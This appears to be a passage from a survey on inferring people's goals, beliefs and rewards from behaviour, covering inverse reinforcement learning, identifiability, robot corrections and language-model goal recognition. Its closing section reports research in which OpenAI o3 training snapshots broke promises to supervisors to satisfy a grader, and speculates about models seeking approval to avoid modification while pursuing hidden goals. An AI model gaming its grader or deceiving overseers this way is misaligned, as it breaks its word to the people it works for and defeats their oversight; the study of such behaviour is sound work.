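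How much the error matters depends on how the observer uses the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish imitating a person from finding out what she wants. The inferred reward predicts tomorrow's lunch quite well, since she will probably go to the café. But an assistant that used it to order her lunch would choose the wrong place. The predictions would also fail if somebody repaired the sign, because she would switch to noodles while the observer still expected her at the café nine days out of ten.

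One can also describe the error as a mistake about her options. The observer thinks she is choosing between two places, but on most days she thinks only one is open. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such mistakes in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), and according to Skalse and Abate, they showed that the consequences can be catastrophic.

### Why more observation may not settle it

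Suppose the observer notices that she eats noodles exactly when the sign is lit. She may think an unlit sign means the place is shut, or she may know it is still open but enjoy noodles only when the sign is lit. Both explanations fit every lunch she has eaten.

Rawat and Rust call the general difficulty the identification problem. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, complete knowledge of someone's behavior provides ten independent numbers, but by their count it takes 211 to describe her rewards, her beliefs and the rate at which she discounts the future. Economists often narrow the gap by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption rules out the woman's belief about the sign.

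Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments identifies that person's rewards, up to a constant. But the proof takes the behavioral model as given. If the woman moves to another town and misreads the signs there too, an observer who assumes she knows the opening hours will infer her rewards incorrectly in both towns.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. They explained the person's behavior with a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases and false beliefs. They also assumed that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

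Even then, any reward function is possible, because for each one there is a planner that produces her behavior. The simplest such planner ignores the reward altogether. These five explanations all predict the same lunches:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She aims for what she wants, but takes an unlit sign to mean "shut" | Noodles |
| She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Nothing |
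| She does whatever she wants most at that moment | To do exactly what she does |
| She does whatever she wants least at that moment | To do anything else |
| She plans as in the first row, but aims for the opposite of what she wants | To avoid noodles |

Most people would choose the first row, but Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simple explanations would not lead an observer to choose it. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to generate her behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. The second, third and fourth rows need little more than that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

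They think a realistic version of the first row is probably longer, because it has to specify all her errors. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people are willing to pay. In one study the number was the last digits of the person's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of the effect for each product and each person.

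An assistant that chose the wrong row could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the worst possible shortfall. The woman's behavior does not rule out that reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer considers every explanation, including the right one, but has no grounds for choosing it. This is nearly the reverse of the problem with a plan library, in which Kautz's observer reached the wrong conclusion because it considered too few explanations.

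### How far the argument goes

The claim that the realistic explanation is longer than the others is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann presented it as a conjecture. A complete account of human biases would certainly be long, but so would any complete description of human behavior, and the account of biases might still be the shortest way to generate that behavior. If people's brains combine something like wants with something like flawed planning, a program that works the same way could be shorter than one that only stores the resulting behavior.

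The argument also seems to count against ordinary science. One could replace the laws of physics with a single law stating that everything happens exactly as it does, and that law would be no longer than the shortest description of events. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant needs more than predictions. All five rows give the same prediction of where the woman will eat, but they differ on where she would like to eat.

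The last row is harder to dismiss. A program that maximizes a reward is about as long as one that minimizes a cost, and engineers use both, so simplicity barely helps in deciding whether a high number stands for something she wants or wants to avoid. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann thought the task might still be possible, but that an observer would need "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which it can't learn from behavior alone. One might be that people go to restaurants for the food, not the neon. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

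The problem remains open. Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey describes identification as a basic challenge for both economics and machine learning. It includes an example similar to the third row, in which the reward for each action equals the logarithm of that action's probability. Such a reward fits any behavior perfectly. The survey also cites work showing that an observer can sometimes predict how people would respond to a change without knowing their exact rewards.

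### Which modeling errors are tolerable

No behavioral model will match real people exactly, so it would help to know which errors do little damage. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the three most common models. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they assumed that the observer has seen enough to know the person's behavior exactly. They asked when the same behavior is sure to be best under both the inferred reward and the real one. They also used a stricter test, which was whether all possible ways of behaving rank in the same order under both rewards.

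| Assumption about the person | Errors that leave the best behavior unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| She always acts optimally | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the assumption is right |
| Noisy rationality | Any pattern of mistakes in which every action has some chance and the best is the likeliest | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy: she values variety in her actions as well as reward | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

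The standard formula does well in the middle row. Suppose another customer knows that both places are open, prefers noodles, and eats them 60% of the time for reasons unrelated to the formula. The observer will still infer that he prefers noodles. A wrong β matters even less. If the right value were 2 instead of 1, an estimated preference of 2.2 units would shrink to 1.1 but keep the same direction.

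The woman with the sign falls outside this guarantee, because the best action is the one she takes least often. The observer also has the wrong model of how she thinks actions lead to results, since she is choosing well for a world in which an unlit sign means a locked door. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models can guarantee a correct inference of the best behavior if the observer is wrong about this, or about how much the person discounts the future.

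Their 2024 paper showed that a small error about discounting or about the results of actions can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, though they had expected only a small one. The paper measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all behavior identically, to 1. At 0.5, they have almost nothing in common. If the observer is wrong by any amount about discounting or the results of actions, it can't guarantee that the reward it infers will differ from the true one by less than 0.5.

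Suppose, for example, that the observer assumes the woman values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 times the same reward today. It then can't tell whether she also gains 900 units on entering the café and loses 1,000 the next day, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If her real discount factor is 0.91, those two amounts are together worth 900 − 910 = −10 to her, a loss far larger than the 2.2 units at stake in her choice of lunch. If the amounts were a hundred times larger, the loss would be 1,000. However small the error in the discount factor, some pair of hidden rewards is large enough for its effect to outweigh those 2.2 units.

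These results cover the worst case, and few people have hidden rewards like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the space of rewards might remove such cases, but the observer would then need to be sure that the restricted space still contained the real reward, which brings back the completeness assumption. A designer who excludes strange rewards to make inference reliable is doing much the same as Kautz, who excluded unlisted plans to make deduction possible.

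Their later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), also discusses experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues. Chan's group used several models of human bias from psychology and confirmed that a wrong behavioral model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also found that a more accurate model reduced the errors, which the worst-case theorems don't guarantee.

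### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

The direct remedy in the café example is to infer the woman's beliefs and preferences together. Suppose one observer considers two equally likely preferences, 2.2 units in favor of the café or 2.2 units in favor of the noodle bar, and assigns a 10% probability to her taking an unlit sign to mean "shut". A second observer considers the same two preferences but assumes she knows that both places are open.

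| What the observer has seen | Chance that she prefers noodles, if it assumes she knows | Chance that she prefers noodles, if it also infers her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nine café lunches, sign unlit | 1 in 387 million | 18% |
| Then noodles, sign lit | 1 in 43 million | 67% |
| 100 days in the same pattern | Practically zero | Practically 100% |

After nine days, the observer that infers her belief still favors the café, but it also gives the alternative some probability. The tenth day provides strong evidence because she can then choose freely under either hypothesis about her beliefs. More data now leads this observer to the right answer. But it succeeds partly because it never considers that she might like neon. If it gave that reward the same prior probability as the mistaken belief, the two explanations would always remain equally probable.

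Psychologists have found that people reason in roughly this way. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called their model of this reasoning Bayesian theory of mind. They showed people animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one, he walks past a Korean truck to look at the other spot, which is behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers tended to conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which wasn't on campus that day. A program that inferred beliefs and desires together gave similar ratings, though it matched people's judgments of what he wanted more closely than their judgments of what he believed. The program could infer that he wanted the Mexican truck because that was one of the three trucks on its list, but it couldn't have inferred a goal that wasn't listed, such as looking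 for a friend.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, models biases as well as false beliefs. Someone on his way to a vegetarian café might pass a doughnut shop and give in to temptation. An observer who assumes noisy rationality treats such lapses as accidents and, if they happen often enough, concludes that he prefers doughnuts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the paper as evidence that the standard formula gives wrong results when people repeat mistakes. Evans and colleagues' program could instead infer that he preferred the café but overvalued immediate pleasure. People asked to interpret the same choices also explained them by systematic mistakes. But the designer still has to specify which biases are possible, so the program has the same weakness as the bug lists in tutoring software.

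If the observer knows what someone wants, it can infer her beliefs from her behavior. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine did this for people steering a simulated spacecraft. They gave people tasks with known goals, inferred how each person thought the controls worked, and then replaced the person's commands with ones that would have the effect she intended, which made landing easier. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that used a similar idea to infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves. The study could treat the reward as known because it is safe to assume that a player wants to win the game. In the lunch example, the observer can't treat the reward as known, because it is trying to find out what the woman likes.

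Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version a promising first try. That version started with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusted it to fit someone who made systematic mistakes. This starting point is itself a normative assumption, because it is far from the sign-flipped explanation. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faced significant practical difficulties.

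Recent work has separated some of a person's motives without solving the problem of belief. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) considered agents who weigh their own welfare against that of others, and found that placing the agents in different groups reliably separates the two motives. For example, if the woman ate at the café because her colleague disliked noodles, watching her eat alone would reveal this, but it would not correct an observer who doesn't know about the sign.

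A newer method, *MA-UITD* (2026), infers separate rewards for several agents from recordings of their interactions, using estimates of what the agents expect to happen based on their observed behavior. Its designers leave joint inference of each agent's internal beliefs and rewards to future work. Assuming rational expectations remains one of the main ways to identify rewards in Rawat and Rust's survey, so joint inference is still far from standard practice ten years after Evans and colleagues demonstrated it.

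### When no available reward explains a correction

An observer might at least notice when something is wrong with its space of rewards. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tests for this using the number β in the noisy-rational formula.

The robot was a mechanical arm that carried a cup to a table. It could represent preferences about three features of the movement: its efficiency, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's distance from a laptop. A person might instead want the robot to keep hot coffee away from her body. None of the three features measures distance from her body, so no weighting of them can represent her preference.

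Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer it separately for each possible weighting of the features. If the person's movement is nearly optimal for some weighting, that weighting gets a high β. If her movement looks almost random under every weighting, β is low for all, which suggests she cares about something the robot can't represent. The robot can then ask her what she meant or ignore the movement.

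A β of zero works like the "none of the above" hypothesis under which every sequence of actions is equally probable. It has the same weakness, because a listed explanation only has to predict the actions better than chance to beat it.

In one test, 12 people guided the arm by hand while keeping the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the demonstrations gave a high β to the correct weighting. When people instead kept the cup away from their bodies, β was low throughout, as Bobu and colleagues had predicted. But the test partly failed when the person guiding the arm started from a different position. Some movements that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot became confident that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

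The robot can also mistake an ordinary demonstration for an unexplained one. For the preference about the table, its model expected people to lower the cup at once and keep it low. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure. All 12 demonstrations together pointed to the right feature.

Bobu and colleagues also wanted the robot to learn from a push during a task, which left too little time for the full calculation. They had it compare the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

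β = k ÷ (2λ × (effort of her push − effort of the gentlest push)),

where effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much she is assumed to mind the effort. Suppose she twists the arm to hold the cup upright and, in doing so, moves it slightly closer to the table. Twisting is a very inefficient way to lower a cup. If she wasted a hundred times as much effort as someone who simply pushed down, β would be a hundred times smaller.

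The robot still needed a threshold for how low β could be before it treated a push as unexplained. Bobu and colleagues told people which feature to correct and recorded the values of β when the robot had that feature and when it didn't. This gave them a measured likelihood for unexplained pushes, which designers of plan recognizers rarely had for unlisted plans. However, the measurements came from particular features and tasks, and pushes about something else might produce different values.

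In a further study, 12 participants corrected the robot during four tasks. When they cared about a feature the robot lacked, the robot that estimated β made significantly smaller errors than one that learned from every push. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at understanding them or at doing the task as they wished. The robot had learned to disregard corrections that its features couldn't explain, so it still held the cup at the wrong angle.

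The space of rewards differs from a plan library here too. A library either contains a plan or doesn't, while a weighting of the wrong features can approximate a missing preference and produce nearly the same movements. That can be useful if the robot only has to carry the cup along the same route. But if somebody moves the laptop, a robot that learned to avoid it may bring the coffee closer to the person. *MA-UITD* similarly warns that, in situations unlike those in its recordings, the rewards it estimates depend largely on the assumptions built into the program.

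Bobu and colleagues' test would not have helped the observer at the café. The test can reveal that no available reward fits a person's choices, but here a wrong reward, a preference of 2.2 units for the café, explains the woman's lunches well. Her choices therefore don't look random, and β stays high.

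## Using language models to propose unlisted goals

Bobu and colleagues' robot could sometimes detect that a person cared about something outside its three features, but it couldn't identify what. A language model could probably infer that people don't want hot coffee close to their bodies. It has been trained on a huge amount of text about what people do and why, including what guards do in banks, so a designer doesn't have to list the possible goals. Several recent recognizers give the observed actions to a language model, which proposes explanations in words. The explanations then need to be scored, because a plausible one can be wrong.

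### When the language model scores its own guesses

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) had the language model do both jobs. Their method, thought tracing, starts with a written account of someone's behavior. The model separates the person's actions from everything else in the account and works out what the person could see at each point. It then writes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking.

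Suppose a man puts his bow in the car. The four hypotheses are that he is going hunting, practicing at a range, selling the bow or returning it to a friend. He then drives to the woods. The model rates how likely this action would be under each hypothesis, using a six-point scale from "very likely" (around 90%) to "very unlikely" (below 10%). If hunting gets 0.9 and the others get 0.1 each, dividing by the total gives hunting a weight of 75%. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program redraws all four in proportion to their weights, so the weak ones tend to disappear. After the next action, the model revises each hypothesis to fit, so "he is going hunting" might become "he is looking for deer by the stream".

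Kim and colleagues gave the resulting notes to the same language models and asked them questions. One test had 600 questions about stories in which a character might or might not be mistaken.

| Correct answers | Character is mistaken | Character is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o with thought tracing | 84.5% | 67.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |

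Thought tracing made GPT-4o much better at recognizing false beliefs but worse when there were none. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was almost perfect on characters with false beliefs but wrong about half of the others. An assistant that erred this way would correct many people who had made no mistake. Thought tracing improved both scores for Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

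The method did less well with goals. In a test about people searching for things at home, thought tracing alone lowered all four models' accuracy on questions about goals, with Llama's falling from 42.9% to 27.6%. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised three of the models above their original accuracy. The models often inferred that someone was looking for an object he had repeatedly come across, although a person who sees an object and keeps searching probably wants something else. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) also found that reasoning about goals was the hardest of its tasks for language models.

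### Letting a planner do the scoring

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to propose hypotheses and a planner to score them. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, then must do it with different objects in a different layout. The model writes each hypothesis as a short program that turns a scene into goals and constraints for the planner.

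Suppose someone carries a mug to a coaster, keeping it upright. The model might propose that she wanted to put the mug down, to put it on the coaster, or to put it on the coaster without tipping it. The planner scores these in three ways:

- It checks that the demonstration achieved the proposed goal and respected its constraints. If not, it rules the proposal out.
- It compares what she did with other ways of reaching the goal. A detour suggests an extra subgoal only if a more direct route was available.
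- It estimates how surprising her movements would be if she had wanted something less specific.

For the third check, suppose a tenth of the easy ways to put a mug down leave it on the coaster, and a twentieth of those keep it upright throughout. If she had only wanted to put the mug down, the chance of her movements doing both would be 1 in 200. This favors the most specific proposal by a factor of 200, other things being equal. The program sends the model the scores and a list of the constraints that failed. The model keeps the best proposals and revises or replaces the rest.

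The demonstrators' intentions weren't on any list, so this tests whether the system can recognize unlisted goals. After one demonstration, the system's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems that used a vision-language model and a planner but not this kind of scoring. After three demonstrations, the difference was 28 points.

But the first check assumes that the person succeeded. If she had tried to hang the mug on a hook and dropped it, the planner would have ruled out her real intention. This assumption is reasonable when someone is teaching a robot, but it would rule out the goal of the Linux user who never found his file with "grep". The proposals also have to use relations that the robot can detect, such as "in", "on" and "upright". If she had moved the mug to keep it warm, the robot could at best have learned where she put it.

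Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, tested directly whether a separate scorer helps. A language model wrote a formal description of a situation and the person in it. Either a planning-based inference program or the same language model then judged what the person wanted and believed. One test used the food-truck scenario from research on Bayesian theory of mind.

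| Correlation with people's ratings | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the description, program infers | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Language model does both | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, on its own | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The stronger model did about as well as the combined system on most of a set of maze puzzles, so the advantage of a separate scorer may shrink as language models improve. The questions also named the goals to rate, so this experiment compares ways of scoring them and doesn't test whether a model can think of them.

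### A system that prefers confident answers

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, used a probabilistic model as the scorer. The language model proposes possible goals and beliefs, discards the unlikely ones, and estimates how probable each action would be for someone with a given goal and belief. Bayes' rule combines these estimates. The program can then revise its model of the person by adding another kind of mental state or considering earlier events. It adds a mental state only if this raises

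utility = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental states),

where the uncertainty is entropy and α is the cost of making the model more complicated. AutoToM did better than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but the formula rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

The woman at the café eats there because she thinks the noodle bar is closed. After nine lunches, an observer that considers her possible belief about the sign is closer to the truth than one that ignores it, but less certain. Because of this lower certainty, adding the belief would reduce the utility, and AutoToM would leave it out. It would avoid this error only if the language model had included beliefs in its first proposal.

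### Language models with a fixed list

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* compares four language models with a landmark-based recognizer on the same planning problems. Every recognizer received the action model, the starting situation and a list of goals that included the true one. An answer counted as correct if the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

| Correct answers | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
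|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS beat the landmark method when given few actions, but partly because it named more possible goals, an average of 4.9 compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o did almost no better when given the whole plan.

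The models' explanations were often unreliable too. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation for its scores was that none of the listed goals included a certain block, when several did. The prompt required the scores before the explanation, which may have hurt the models' performance because they couldn't reason in writing first.

### Do the proposals favor common behavior?

The evidence suggests that they do. According to the study, GPT-4o's results were flat because it relied on its general knowledge and made little use of the actions. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a more specific failure, in which a model predicted that its partner would look for food in the kitchen, although nothing in the simulated house made food more likely to be there. Kim and colleagues replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters in their household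 test because some objects were in unusual places, such as a remote control in a fridge.

People make similar errors. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked people to guess which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks, without giving them a list of possible words. One program proposed words from familiar combinations of subgoals and rejected those that didn't fit the speller's moves. It predicted people's guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of words did. It also reproduced their wrong guesses when the first few blocks were misleading. At identifying the actual word, it was about as accurate as exact inference and needed much less computation.

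Favoring common behavior is often correct, and Kautz's observer needed to do so to infer a guard rather than a robber. But the model may never propose a rare goal. Suppose one in fifty people who act this way has a certain goal, and a model proposes each goal as often as it occurs among them. Four independent proposals would include that goal about 8% of the time, and forty would include it about 55% of the time. Generating more proposals therefore helps, but each one has to be scored.

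### Behavior that should make no sense

Pollack thought "Huh?" was the right response to a man who wanted to stand on his head to talk to Kathy. A language model could easily invent a reason, perhaps that Kathy teaches yoga. Whether it should accept that reason depends on the scoring. Thought tracing has the same weakness in its scoring as a Bayesian recognizer with a fixed list. If all four hypotheses make an action "very unlikely", each still gets a weight of 25%. A designer could keep the original ratings and have the program ask for help when they are all low.

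Some language models report that behavior makes no sense, but they can be wrong. In the goal recognition study, the plans were all sound, but the observer had missed some of the steps, and the prompt didn't mention this. Qwen sometimes noticed that an action's preconditions weren't met, called the sequence impossible and refused to answer. GPT-OSS did something similar in one problem by giving every goal the same score, but in another it ignored the gap and carried on.

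### Requests that rest on a mistake

An assistant can often ask the person what he means. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, examined how often coding agents receive mistaken requests. They had software experts review 100 real sessions, each with more than eight turns. In 47 of them, the user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both, and following it literally would not have finished the task.

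| What the agent did | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 (46.8%) |
| Asked for clarification but accepted the mistaken framing | 16 (34.0%) |
| Noticed the problem and acted on it | 9 (19.1%) |

The middle row shows why counting an agent's questions is a poor test. In one of Ruan and colleagues' examples, a program can't find a package, so the user asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. An agent that asked which version to install would be seeking clarification but would still miss the mistake.

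Ruan and colleagues also used a language model to help write 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a false belief, and they scored each solution against a checklist. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 24% when they just asked it to help and 26% when they told it to reason step by step. It averaged 37% when they told it to infer the user's beliefs and background first, and adding a record of ten earlier turns raised this to 68%. The model could evidently infer more about users than it used when only asked for help.

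Like Calistri's transcripts, these scenarios are limited because every user in them is mistaken. An assistant that always suspected a false belief would not be penalized, whereas in the real sessions 53 of the 100 instructions were complete and correct. The results for o1 suggest that this limitation matters. In a further test, giving models a different user's beliefs made their solutions worse on average.

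Sometimes the assistant should check the facts before asking anything. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a failure in which an agent accepts a user's vague description of a device even though it could check the device's state with a tool. In another, the agent wrongly concludes that it lacks a tool and asks the user a question it could have answered itself.

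An assistant also has to decide when a mistake is worth mentioning. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) says nothing about a person's false belief until the belief gets in their way. For example, it waits until David has failed to find an apple, then brings him one from the refrigerator. This avoids needless corrections, but waiting would be a bad rule when someone is about to delete the wrong files.

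### When the actor is a language model

Researchers also try to infer the goals of language models from their behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this is harder than inferring the goals of animals, because we can usually assume that animals want things like food or safety. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations of the two can explain the same action.

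Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, dealt with this by changing the model's beliefs. They wanted to know whether a model was trying to do what its developers intended or what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. The two goals usually lead to the same action, so ordinary behavior can't show which one the model is pursuing.

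Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers didn't put the claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

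| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the model had been following its leaders' wishes, it would have broken more promises in the second column, where they wanted the task finished. It broke fewer there, and the effect was much stronger late in training. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the earlier snapshot break fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspected that so much text about honesty had made honesty more salient. Comparing two copies reduces this problem, because both were given text about honesty.

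This method avoids the problem of the woman who thought the door was locked, because the researchers choose what the actor believes instead of guessing. But it still compares only the goals they thought of. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or so that its developers won't modify it and it can pursue another goal later. It would break the same promises in either case, and the researchers couldn't tell from the experiment what that other goal was.
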